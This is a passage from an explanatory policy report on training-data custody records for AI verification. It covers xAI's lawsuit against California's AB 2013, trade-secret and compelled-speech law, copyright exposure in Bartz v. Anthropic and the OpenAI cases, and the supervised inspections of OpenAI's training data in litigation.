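Hattingh answers that California has long required companies to disclose information such as the chemicals in cleaning products and cookware, and that no tradition protects general summaries of AI training data. Hattingh also argues that a company entering a new industry in 2023 should have expected regulation to follow. That argument is more convincing for xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4, which came out in 2025, after the governor had signed the bill, than for Grok-1, which came out in November 2023, before the bill existed.

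The speech claim rests on the First Amendment, which protects a speaker's choice to stay silent, even about facts. Its strength depends on which test the court applies. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which requires the state to show a compelling interest and a rule that fits it closely. Few laws pass that test. Under intermediate scrutiny, which courts often use for commercial speech, the rule must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer* (1985) and applies to factual, uncontroversial information about a product or service.

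xAI complains that the statute is vague because it never defines "dataset" and leaves unclear whether a high-level summary should be 100 words or 100 pages long.

### Judge Bernal's order

District Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets but found that xAI had described the industry instead of its own practices. The company had not alleged that it used data nobody else had, that its datasets were much larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were unusual. It also acknowledged in its complaint that many AI companies' datasets overlap.

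A company in xAI's position would worry about having to describe a secret to protect it. But courts can let parties file such details under seal, so xAI may still be able to fix this part of its case.

xAI came closer on free speech. Bernal found that AB 2013 requires companies to speak directly to the public, which would normally lead to strict scrutiny. But he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help people decide which AI product to use, and so he applied the intermediate test. He was unconvinced by xAI's argument that no consumer could learn anything useful from them. He also said there was too little evidence so far to decide whether the law demands more than it needs to.

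Bernal wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026), but an injunction requires a likelihood. On vagueness, he noted that xAI's own complaint used the word "dataset" throughout without apparent trouble. He did not rule the law constitutional, as the law firm Jones Walker stresses in *When Courts Become the Regulator*.

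### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. As Popular AI recounts, the company argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what data to collect. California replied that xAI had yet to identify one specific secret it would have to publish.

Several groups filed briefs supporting the state. LASST's *Brief of Amici Curiae Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology* (2026) compares the summary to an ingredient label, as the Transparency Coalition does, and points out that developers do not have to hand over datasets or source code. In *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, urges courts to apply a relaxed standard of review to laws that give people accurate information about commercial products.

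The judges heard the case on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand this kind of information ends. The question is hard for California because almost any fact about a product might help some consumer, and the same reasoning could support a demand for the data mixture. Under an agreement that bans particular data, a government would have a clearer answer, since it could limit its demands to what it needs to check the ban. As of November 28, the court had not published a decision, and AB 2013 remained in force.

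If the judges apply strict scrutiny to xAI's speech claim and strike down AB 2013, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Two campaigners quoted in the article expect xAI to lose, though both belong to groups that oppose its suit.

A Supreme Court case about drug prices could change the property side. Oregon requires drug makers to report information about certain medicines and may publish the parts they mark as trade secrets only if that serves the public interest. The Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld the law. In its petition to the Supreme Court, the industry's trade association, PhRMA (2026), reads the ruling to mean that drug makers can never bring a takings claim over their trade secrets. According to SCOTUSblog's *PhRMA v. O’Day*, the justices are considering whether companies in "highly regulated" industries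 automatically lack reasonable expectations of secrecy.

On June 22, 2026, the Supreme Court asked for the federal government's views on drug companies' compelled-speech challenge to Oregon, a step it takes in about a dozen cases a term (Morgan, 2026, *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*). xAI (2026) filed its own brief in the case, saying the Oregon ruling harms it too. If the justices side with the drug makers, a government could not defeat every takings claim simply by pointing out that AI has become a regulated industry.

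### Redaction and confidential access

California's other main AI disclosure law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) of 2025, avoids much of this dispute. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but lets them redact trade secrets. A developer that redacts text must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, adds that the state must leave trade secrets out of its public reports. He calls these provisions a safety valve that makes a takings claim less likely, though they may make the law less useful.

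Redaction would not work for checking training data, because the developer could black out the entries a verifier needs. The EU AI Act of 2024 comes closer to what a verifier would want by requiring providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and keep more detailed documentation for the EU's AI Office. The documentation covers the type and origin of the data and how the provider selected, cleaned and filtered it. For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, national authorities can demand full access to the training datasets.

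In return, Article 78 of the Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets. They may request only the data strictly necessary for their work, must keep it secure and must delete it once they no longer need it. The article also lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with regulators outside the EU with whom they have agreements guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. A treaty's inspectorate could use a similar arrangement, although the Act was not written for sharing files with a rival state.

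### Would trade agreements get in the way?

Some trade agreements stop governments from demanding a foreign company's source code. Article 19.16 of the 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada is one of the broadest such rules. It bars members from requiring access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for selling or using the software in their territory. An exception lets regulators and courts obtain the code for a specific investigation or inspection if they protect it from unauthorised disclosure. The CPTPP, a Pacific trade pact, has a narrower clause that covers only mass-market software and does not mention algorithms.

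Most of a custody record falls outside these clauses, because web pages, supplier contracts and hashes are not source code, and a data mixture is usually a short list of numbers. Filter programs are source code, however, and they are among the things a verifier would most like to see. Under the North American agreement, an inspector could probably read them during a specific inspection. A rule requiring every foreign developer to deposit its filter programs with a government office before selling a model would be much harder to defend.

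The clauses protect only companies from other member countries, so they would not stop the United States from demanding an American developer's code. Governments that join a custody regime could also agree to set the clauses aside among themselves. Support for such clauses has also weakened. The United States stopped backing one in global e-commerce talks in October 2023, and negotiators left it out of the text they produced in July 2024.

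The United States and China have no such clause, but their January 2020 trade agreement sets rules for how Chinese officials handle companies' secrets. Agencies may request only the information they need, must limit access to the staff who need it, and must keep it from outside experts who compete with the company. The two governments wrote these rules for ordinary regulators, but the rules show that they have already negotiated over this problem.

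### How a treaty could limit takings claims

The simplest way for a government to protect itself is to give advance notice. If a treaty takes effect in 2028 and covers models trained from then on, developers will know the terms before they start. But developers reuse old data. The Court in *Monsanto* looked at when the company handed over its data, while Sokhansanj looks at the law in force when the owner developed the information. On his reading, a developer could object to opening records of data it collected in 2024, even if it used that data to train a model in 2028. The treaty could reduce this problem by letting the developer choose between opening the old records and leaving that data out of new models.

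A demand for the records of finished models gives developers no such choice, because they cannot go back and train the models differently. This is the weak point of AB 2013, which reaches back to 2022. A treaty covering existing models would have a better chance if it relied on sealed records or automated checks, which reveal little or nothing about the training recipe.

Confidentiality helps because it preserves the secret. One of xAI's complaints about AB 2013 is that it gives companies no way to mark information as confidential, and that complaint would not apply to a private inspection. But the protection depends on whether the inspector's duty of confidentiality can be enforced. An American court can punish an American official who leaks a filter program, but it has little power over an inspector who has gone home to a rival country. A developer could argue that showing the program to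 such an inspector is as bad as disclosing it to a competitor.

Whether an inspection is a taking also depends on its form. xAI relies on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that a California regulation giving union organisers a right to enter farms was a taking. Under the same opinion, health and safety inspections are generally not takings when the government makes access a condition of a permit. A licence for large training runs that required inspection would fit that exception better than a free-standing right of entry.

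If all this fails, the government can compensate the developer. Under *Monsanto*, a developer that can claim compensation from the federal government cannot use the Takings Clause to block the disclosure. xAI argues that California offers no way to get compensation, but Congress could provide one in a law implementing a treaty, as it did for chemical-weapons inspections. Courts would then have to value the secret. A rival that stole a data mixture might save only the cost of finding its own, but xAI would presumably ask to be paid for its whole competitive edge.

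## How would a custody record expose a developer to copyright claims?

A developer with a complete custody record would be storing much of the evidence that copyright owners could use against it in court. Confidentiality rules can keep a trade secret from competitors, but they offer little protection in a copyright suit, because a judge can order the developer to show confidential documents to the people suing it. The risk depends mostly on how the developer got the works and whether their owners can sue in the United States.

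### From a log entry to a lawsuit

A custody record's entry for a novel might give the title, the ISBN (the number that identifies an edition of a book), the pirate website that supplied the file, the engineer who ordered the download and the training runs that used it. The author's lawyers can use the ISBN to find the book in the US Copyright Office's register and see who owns the rights. The list of training runs proves copying, which outsiders can rarely prove from the finished model. The web address suggests that nobody paid for the book. If the engineer also left a note about the site's reputation, the lawyers can argue that the company infringed knowingly, which can greatly increase the damages.

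Much of this happened in *Bartz v. Anthropic* without any custody regime. In 2024 three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. They wanted to sue on behalf of every copyright owner in the same position. Anthropic objected that it would be a nightmare to work out which books it had downloaded and who owned the copyrights.

Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the class action go ahead in July 2025. In his *Order on Class Certification* (2025), he pointed out that Anthropic had already needed to identify the books for its own purposes. It had catalogues with ISBNs for its two largest pirate collections and used hashes to compare files. The catalogues and hashes helped it remove duplicates, study which kinds of book improved its models and stop Claude from reproducing copyrighted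 passages. Anthropic also needed to know which books to buy after it stopped training on pirated copies and its models got worse.

Internal messages were evidence of what Anthropic's staff knew. Before a download in July 2022, a co-founder welcomed a new copy of a pirate library that the FBI had shut down, and a colleague replied "zlibrary my beloved". Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* adds that Anthropic later became "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons".

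Poor records kept one of Anthropic's pirate collections out of a copyright class action. Books3, the first it acquired, held 196,640 books but came with much less information about them than the later collections. Judge Alsup excluded it because the titles and authors would have been too hard to identify, according to Publishers Weekly's *Judge Rules Class Action Suit Against Anthropic Can Proceed* (2025). The owners could still sue individually, but few would do that over a single book. At the roughly $3,000 per book that Anthropic later agreed to pay, Books3 would have cost it about $590 million more, although overlaps with the other libraries and missing registrations would have cut that sharply. A custody regime would end this accidental protection because it requires a proper entry for every source.

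### Getting hold of the record

In the United States, people who sue can demand relevant documents from the other side, usually after a judge has declined to dismiss the case. This process, called discovery, covers trade secrets too, but the judge normally limits who may read them, as happened when authors' lawyers inspected OpenAI's training data.

Plaintiffs might also seek the custody record from the verifier. They could subpoena an American regulator or a court-appointed expert, though government agencies often resist. An international inspectorate would be harder to subpoena, because a 1945 US law makes the archives of designated international organisations inviolable. Inspectors from a rival state would probably ignore an American subpoena, but they could leak a list of pirated books to hurt a competitor of their own country's firms.

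A copyright owner needs enough facts for a plausible claim before discovery starts. An inspection would provide them if it led to a public finding that the developer had used a pirate library. This matters more than access to the verifier's copy of the custody record, which most plaintiffs would not need because the developer has the same log.

The record also extends the period in which owners can sue. US law gives them three years, but most courts count from when the owner discovered the infringement or should have discovered it. In *Warner Chappell v. Nealy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an owner with a timely claim can recover damages however old the infringement is. If a developer seals its record in 2027 and a verifier opens it in 2034, authors could sue over a model that nobody uses any more. A developer with doubtful sources would therefore be reluctant to create a sealed record.

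### What a list of works could cost

Under US law, a copyright owner who registered a work in time can ask for statutory damages instead of proving a loss. The court sets the amount for each work, normally between $750 and $30,000. The maximum rises to $150,000 for wilful infringement, where the developer knew it was breaking the law or recklessly ignored the risk. A developer that proves it had no reason to think it was infringing may pay as little as $200. The table applies these figures to 500,000 works.

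| Court's finding | Damages per work | Total for 500,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent infringement, lowest award | $200 | $100 million |
| Ordinary or wilful infringement, lowest award | $750 | $375 million |
| Ordinary infringement, highest award | $30,000 | $15 billion |
| Wilful infringement, highest award | $150,000 | $75 billion |

Wilful infringement of 500,000 works could therefore cost from $375 million to $75 billion. The total rises with the number of works, but evidence of what staff knew can change it much more than a few thousand extra titles would. The number of copies or models makes no difference, and the statute counts all parts of a compilation, such as an anthology, as one work.

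Anthropic settled near the bottom of the range, agreeing to pay $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 works and puts the payment at about $3,000 per work before fees and costs, which is four times the $750 minimum and 2% of the maximum.

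Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies, and damages of $150,000 for each would have totaled more than $1.05 trillion, far more than it agreed to pay. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval* reports that the company complained of "inordinate pressure" to settle and avoid damages of more than $1 trillion.

But only about one eligible work remained for every 15 copies, because many copies were duplicates and a book qualified only if it had an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number and an early enough copyright registration. A custody record with billions of entries would likewise lead to far fewer claims for statutory damages than it has entries, because hardly anyone registers a blog post or forum comment.

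The payment was also not for training on the books, which Alsup had ruled was fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) explains that he found Anthropic had broken the law by saving the pirated books in a "central library" that it would not necessarily use for training. A custody record would include that library if it started at collection, as a verifier would want, but not if it showed only which files went into a model.

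### Keep the files or destroy them?

A custody regime requires developers to keep their data, or at least proof of what it was. In *Bartz*, keeping the data was part of the infringement. Anthropic had stored every pirated copy and meant to keep them "forever".

Alsup accepted that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and keep the scans permanently. Custody therefore conflicts with copyright mainly when the developer had no right to acquire the works. Privacy law creates a similar problem for users' chats.

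The settlement resolves the conflict by requiring Anthropic to destroy the original files from both pirate libraries and any copies that originate from them, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the authors in the case. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* says that the company must do this within 30 days of final judgment and certify the destruction in writing. The National Law Review mentions an exception for files that Anthropic has a duty to preserve. It may matter for some time, because some copyright owners left the settlement and are still suing.

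Good records make it easier for a company to keep a promise to destroy every copy, because it can certify the destruction only if it knows where the copies went. In *What the proposed Anthropic copyright settlement could mean for AI data deletion*, Andrews calls the settlement a warning to companies that do not yet track where their data came from.

Destroying the files makes some checks impossible. Anthropic certifies in the settlement that it did not use the two libraries in any commercial model. To test that statement, a verifier would compare the libraries with each model's training record. After the destruction, the verifier could still do this if Anthropic had kept a hash of every file, along with any secret string added before hashing. The destruction clause covers files and copies, so it probably wouldn't require Anthropic to destroy a catalogue of titles and hashes.

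Hashes cannot replace the data for searches or retraining, so those checks would have to happen before the developer deletes the data, unless the law let someone keep a sealed copy for the verifier.

The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections) and keep the copies to verify their results. Commercial developers rely on a different article, which lets them keep copies only for as long as the mining requires. A custody law could also let commercial developers keep copies for verification.

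### OpenAI's deleted books

Deleting the files before anyone asks for them is risky too. In 2018 an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis. OpenAI made them into two datasets, Books1 and Books2, which it used to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both datasets in mid-2022, before any author had sued.

The authors who later sued accuse OpenAI of hiding its piracy and destroying evidence by deleting the datasets. In the *Class Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI's Objection* (2025), their lawyers write that OpenAI's staff called the datasets LibGen1 and LibGen2, that the company has never deleted any other training dataset, and that these two were still in use at the time. If a jury agreed, it could treat the deletion as a sign that OpenAI knew it was infringing. Wilful infringement raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 per work.

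In March 2024, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". But when the authors asked for details, OpenAI refused to answer because lawyers had taken part in the decision. Conversations in which a client seeks legal advice are normally privileged, so the other side cannot demand them.

On November 24, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had lost this privilege. She ordered it to hand over its 2022 written communications with its in-house lawyers about the reasons for the deletion, and to make the lawyers available for questioning. In her view, OpenAI had disclosed one of the reasons it now called privileged and had repeatedly changed its position. She also thought OpenAI was in effect claiming good faith by denying wilful infringement, so the authors were entitled to see what its lawyers had told it.

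District Judge Sidney Stein reversed the order on February 6, 2026. In *Opinion & Order*, Stein (2026) reasoned that the phrase about non-use revealed no legal advice and that OpenAI had always claimed privilege for its lawyers' advice on the deletion. He also distinguished denying wilfulness, which the authors have to prove, from claiming good faith, which OpenAI would have to prove. OpenAI had promised not to argue at trial that it believed its conduct was legal.

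Both judges agreed the authors had not shown that the lawyers' messages served a crime. By then, OpenAI had recovered versions of the datasets and handed them over, though the authors say these versions are incomplete. Stein decided only which messages the authors may read, so a jury could still hear about the deletion and draw its own conclusion.

The dispute suggests that a custody record can include the date on which a company deleted a dataset and its business reason, since these are ordinary facts that a plaintiff can ask for anyway. The record should leave out legal advice, because most US courts hold that a company gives up its privilege if it shows the advice to a government agency. Congress has made an exception for banks, which can share privileged documents with their supervisors and still withhold them from everyone else. It could do the same for AI developers.

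### Does training infringe copyright at all?

A developer owes nothing for copying that counts as fair use. American judges decide whether copying is fair use by considering factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market for the original. As of November 5, 2026, the courts had not settled whether AI training qualifies, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026).

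Two California judges, Alsup and Vince Chhabria, ruled for developers in June 2025. Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, but he thought copying books for training would often be illegal. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* notes that neither ruling goes far beyond the facts of its own case.

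On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, ruled against Ross Intelligence, the developer of an AI search engine for legal research. Ross had trained the program on about 25,000 memos, whose writers took many of their questions from headnotes in Westlaw, a competing service. A headnote is a short summary of a legal point in a judgment, written by an editor at Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters.

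In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026), Judge Montgomery-Reeves calls the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that Ross's use of Westlaw's headnotes was not fair because Ross used them for a very similar purpose and wanted to compete directly with Westlaw. Ross's program only returned passages from existing judgments and was not generative. Lawyers still expect generative AI cases to test the court's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. In October, Ross indicated that it would ask for a new hearing (MediaPost's *AI Company Plans To Seek New Hearing In Copyright Fight* (2026)).

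The case also shows how much the training data itself can help a plaintiff prove copying. The trial judge compared the questions in the memos with the headnotes and the judgments, and found the copying of 2,243 headnotes so obvious that no reasonable juror could doubt it.

Where the data came from may soon matter more. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rightsholders, filed a brief against OpenAI in October arguing that knowing use of pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. If courts accept that argument, the custody record's entries on sources and staff knowledge would help them decide whether a developer infringed, as well as how much it pays.

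Other jurisdictions start from different rules.

| Jurisdiction | Main rule on commercial training | What owners would look for in a custody record |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Developers may mine works they can lawfully access, unless the owner has opted out | Ignored opt-outs and pirated copies |
| United Kingdom | The exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research | Proof that the copying took place in Britain |
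| Japan | Developers may copy works for data analysis unless this unreasonably harms the owner | Signs that the developer knowingly used pirate sites |
| China | No specific exception; rules from 2023 require lawful sources and respect for intellectual property | Unlawful sources |

Where the model was trained decided much of a British copyright case. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued Stability AI in London over its image generator but dropped its claim about the training because it could not show that any of it had happened in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the model was not an infringing copy of the photographs. A custody record that named the data centre would have shown from the start where the training happened, which could have helped either side.

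The sums at risk outside the United States are usually smaller. China lets courts award up to 5 million yuan when they cannot measure the loss. Courts in the EU, the UK and Japan mostly base damages on the owner's loss, the infringer's profit or a reasonable licence fee. But American law still applies to foreign developers if they copy works in the United States. A treaty that placed data records or inspections there could also make it easier for American plaintiffs to sue foreign developers.

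### Could the law shield the record?

A government could promise that nobody may use inspection findings in a private lawsuit. For that promise to mean much, it has to cover the developer's copy of the record as well as the verifier's. US census law once had this gap. Companies report business information to the Census Bureau in confidence, but in *St. Regis Paper v. United States* (1961) the Supreme Court let another agency demand the copies a company had kept in its own files. The next year, Congress made those copies immune from legal process too.

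Rightsholders would object, with good reason, that such a rule hides infringement. If it covered everything in the custody record, a developer could put its catalogues there and refuse to show them to anyone else. In *Bartz*, that could have hidden the information that identified almost half a million books. OpenAI's critics already accuse it of using a bland name to hide pirated books, and then using its lawyers to keep them hidden.

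A narrower rule would answer much of this objection. After a plane crash, US law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's report out of suits for damages, but the victims' families can still demand the airline's maintenance records. A custody law could similarly protect the verifier's report and any records the developer creates only for the regime, but leave ordinary business records open to discovery. Anthropic's catalogues would have stayed available, because the company used them for its own engineering.

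Under this rule, rightsholders would be roughly as well off as they are without a custody regime. But a sensible developer would keep one log for both purposes, so judges would have to decide entry by entry what the developer would have recorded anyway.

Sealing the record gives the developer only limited protection, because a court can order it to open the files behind the hashes. Rightsholders might prefer an automated check that lets authors submit their own books and learn whether a model was trained on them. The regime could offer this, but doing so would make developers much less willing to join.

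A treaty can avoid part of the problem by keeping the verifier's questions narrow. An inspector looking for attack code or pathogen data does not need to know who wrote the novels in the collection or where the developer got them. An automated check would produce no list of works for a plaintiff to demand, though the developer's own log would still be open to discovery. Unless the samples come only from technical text, supervised reading is riskier because an inspector may recognise a pirated book.

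A developer can avoid copyright claims by licensing the works it trains on, rather than by hiding the evidence that it used them. The Copyright Alliance argues that a strong market for AI training licences already exists. Book licences look affordable for the largest developers. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books would have been 1.5% of a $100 billion budget, and a licence for books it had bought might well have cost less. Web text is harder to license because it has many millions of owners and no organisation can grant a licence for all of it.

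A licence for future training also leaves a developer open to lawsuits over past copying unless the copyright owners agree to drop those claims. The Anthropic settlement, by contrast, releases past claims over the listed books but gives no permission for anything after August 25, 2025.

Legislators could offer developers an amnesty for past copying. For example, a developer that disclosed its past sources might pay a fixed $750 per registered work and face no claim for wilful damages. For 500,000 works, it would pay $375 million, a quarter of what Anthropic paid in its settlement. Many rightsholders would call this a discount for piracy, but it would pay owners whose books appear only in poorly labelled collections such as Books3, who got nothing from the settlement.

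## What happened when opponents in court inspected OpenAI's training data?

Since 2024, lawyers and experts for authors and newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in American courts have searched the training data behind its GPT models. The two sides negotiated the rules for these searches, and judges approved them.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and two months later it asked for documents showing which of its articles OpenAI had used. OpenAI offered to let the Times inspect the training data itself. American procedure generally allows a company to open its files as it normally keeps them instead of searching them for its opponent. At a hearing on September 12, 2024, OpenAI's lawyer said the company did not have tools to search the datasets efficiently, and that a search would take either side a very long time. The company proposed a single room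 in San Francisco where the other side could work on OpenAI's laptops. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang called this a "very, very tightly controlled environment", and the room became known as the "sandbox". This account of the hearing comes from a motion by the Times, the Daily News and several other publishers (News Plaintiffs, 2026), which asks the court to punish OpenAI.

### The rules of the room

The authors suing OpenAI in California got similar terms in the same month. Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024) reports that their lawyers would work at OpenAI's San Francisco office on a computer with no internet or network connection. Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024) reports that a federal magistrate judge adopted these terms.

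Judge Wang approved the New York version of the inspection rules on October 4, 2024 (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, *Stipulation and Order*, 2024). OpenAI had to provide a secured laptop connected to a host computer that held the training data, and to send a directory of the data in advance. Only people allowed to see "attorneys' eyes only" material, which usually means outside lawyers and hired experts, could enter the inspection room. OpenAI was entitled to each visitor's name five business days before the first visit. Visitors had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, show government photo identification, and sign in and out every day.

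With five days' notice, OpenAI's opponents could inspect the data from 8:30 to 5:00 on business days, and could ask OpenAI to keep the system running overnight for long searches. To use their own software, they had to pay for the licence and send the program to OpenAI seven days ahead. OpenAI could refuse it only on reasonable grounds.

The visitors had to leave phones, cameras and drives outside. They took notes on a separate computer, where they could record file names, numbers of hits and match scores but could not copy any training text. They could not encrypt the notes, and at the end of the day they copied them onto their own drive under OpenAI's supervision. OpenAI's staff could watch from outside the room, but only to make sure nobody recorded or copied the data. To get a passage for use in court, the visitors saved it in a folder named "Print Request" with its file name and line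 numbers. OpenAI then had seven business days to hand over a copy or object, and the visitors could ask the judge to rule on an objection.

Microsoft agreed to nearly the same rules in a *Stipulation and Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. In the suit over pirated books, Anthropic and the Bartz plaintiffs negotiated their own version, which appears in their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order Regarding Training Data* (2025).

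| Term | OpenAI, October 2024 | Anthropic, February 2025 (proposed) | Microsoft, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Data used to train the relevant models | Training data and source code | Data used after pretraining only |
| Place | OpenAI's San Francisco office, or a secure site it chooses | Anthropic's San Francisco office, or a secure site it chooses | A secure site Microsoft chooses |
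| Search tools supplied | "Sufficient" tools, which the order does not name | The Python programming language and four named packages | "Sufficient" tools, which the order does not name |
| Notice for extra software | 7 days | 5 days | 7 days |
| Time to answer a request for copies | 7 business days | 5 business days | 7 business days |
| Copies for use off site | Only passages for court papers | Portions of the data, if both sides agree | Only passages for court papers |

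The most useful difference for an inspector is that Anthropic's version names the tools. An expert who knows the machine runs Python 3.9 with particular packages can write and test a search before travelling. Anthropic's version also lets inspectors use a script to select passages for copying.

Courts can order more than supervised reading. In the California authors' case, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce a complete dataset and told the parties to file, under seal, a plan to protect it from hackers, according to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025).

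### Five weeks of breakdowns

The newspapers' experts started work in October 2024. By November 1, lawyers and experts had spent 27 person-days in the room and had found millions of the newspapers' works in the data. The newspapers complained that nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week had lost them many hours of access. They also said OpenAI had refused to install some of their software, installed other programs late or wrongly, and shut down searches that were still running. These complaints come from a joint letter to Judge Wang, in which OpenAI also gave its side.

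OpenAI replied in the same letter that there was no "sandbox". It said it had copied several hundred terabytes of text into a storage system only for the plaintiffs, built a powerful virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) to search it, and installed hundreds of tools. It also said that some of the software the newspapers requested was for maps and audio, and some did not exist. OpenAI blamed the disruptions on badly formed searches that overwhelmed the file system, and said the disruptions stopped once the newspapers' experts followed its advice on managing the machine's resources. It added that other plaintiffs' inspections had gone smoothly.

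Both accounts could be largely true. But if a badly written search can crash the system, the system is a fragile way to search hundreds of terabytes.

A worse breakdown followed on November 14, when OpenAI's engineers erased the newspapers' programs and search results from one of two virtual machines. Austin (2024) reports that OpenAI recovered most of the files but not their names or folders. Without those, the newspapers could not use the files to show where in the training data their articles appeared. Karpan (2024), in *NYT To OpenAI*, puts the loss at a week's worth of results. The newspapers did not accuse OpenAI of erasing the files on purpose. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the newspapers had requested the change that wiped the folders, and had been wrongly saving their results on a drive meant for temporary files. It also says that no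 actual data was lost and that the newspapers only had to rerun their searches.

Austin also reports that the newspapers' lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching between November 1 and November 20, when they filed their letter about the erasure. Added to the earlier 27 days, that makes about 45 working days in roughly five weeks. Many of them also had to cross the country for the search.

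Neither side has published the cost of the inspection alone. The New York Times Company reported spending $10.8 million on generative AI lawsuits in 2024, but that covers all its legal work in those cases. OpenAI says it has spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on producing evidence, according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). That total also covers far more than the training data.

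### Did OpenAI already have a way to search?

The newspapers suing OpenAI wanted it to search its training data for their works. In October 2024, they asked OpenAI to admit or deny that it had trained its models on each of the nearly 20 million works in their suit. By OpenAI's count, this amounted to almost 500 million separate questions. OpenAI said it had offered to run some of the more clearly defined searches, but that the newspapers had not sent the information it needed. According to the newspapers, the two sides then spent another three months negotiating which searches OpenAI would run.

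The newspapers first saw the name Project Giraffe in a list of search terms attached to a June 2024 email. Giraffe was OpenAI's internal effort to stop its models from regurgitating, or repeating their training text almost word for word. In February 2025 the newspapers asked about several datasets they had found in Giraffe's files. OpenAI handed over some of them in June 2025, but the newspapers say it would not explain what they were for.

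OpenAI's opponents got more of an explanation in April 2026, when Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee, testified on the company's behalf for the second time. According to a newspaper report that Currier reposted, Judge Wang had ordered three and a half more hours of questioning because Monaco had been badly prepared the first time.

The News Plaintiffs say Monaco's testimony shows that OpenAI had built tools to search its training datasets for their content. OpenAI then pruned the results, keeping Times articles that a model was likely to regurgitate and removing the rest. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI had these tools before the lawsuit, which would mean that it misled the court in September 2024 and that their work in the sandbox was unnecessary.

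The public copy of the motion blacks out most of this testimony, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the searches were. A tool that finds Times articles in a few datasets might not help find 20 million works from many publishers in hundreds of terabytes. OpenAI told the court in February 2025 that the Giraffe tool the newspapers had identified did not work in a way that fitted their request. Still, if OpenAI had already searched for Times articles, it could have said so at the hearing, and Judge Wang might have ordered a different arrangement.

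The newspapers' motion for sanctions, filed on July 9, 2026, mostly concerns ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI deleted or withheld. On the training data, the newspapers mainly want OpenAI to pay for the time their lawyers and experts spent inspecting it. OpenAI responded in mid-August that the newspapers were trying to "rewrite history" and wanted an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex. OpenAI also described the conduct at issue as routine in heavily litigated cases, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026). The court had apparently not ruled on the motion by early December 2026.

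### What a verifier could learn from the sandbox

Getting into the inspection room was easier than searching the data. If 300 terabytes held only plain English text, at about six bytes a word, that would be 50 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need more than a million years to finish. An inspector therefore depends on the speed of the machine, the software on it and a good directory.

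Inspectors can miss a dataset they are looking for. The newspapers fought for months to obtain a collection of 78 million ChatGPT conversations. In May 2026, OpenAI told them that the collection had been on the training-data machine since April 2025. The newspapers suspect that OpenAI either buried it there or did not know it was there. With a complete custody record, they would have known where to look.

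A custody regime should settle which tools inspectors will use before their first visit. The agreement could specify the software, the minimum speed of the machine and how long a search may run, and let inspectors practise on a dummy dataset. It should also say who can see the search terms. The newspapers gave OpenAI tens of gigabytes of their own files to load onto the machine, which did little harm if the files were articles they had already published. An inspector checking for pathogen data might have to search for dangerous sequences, and would not want to give the developer a list of them.

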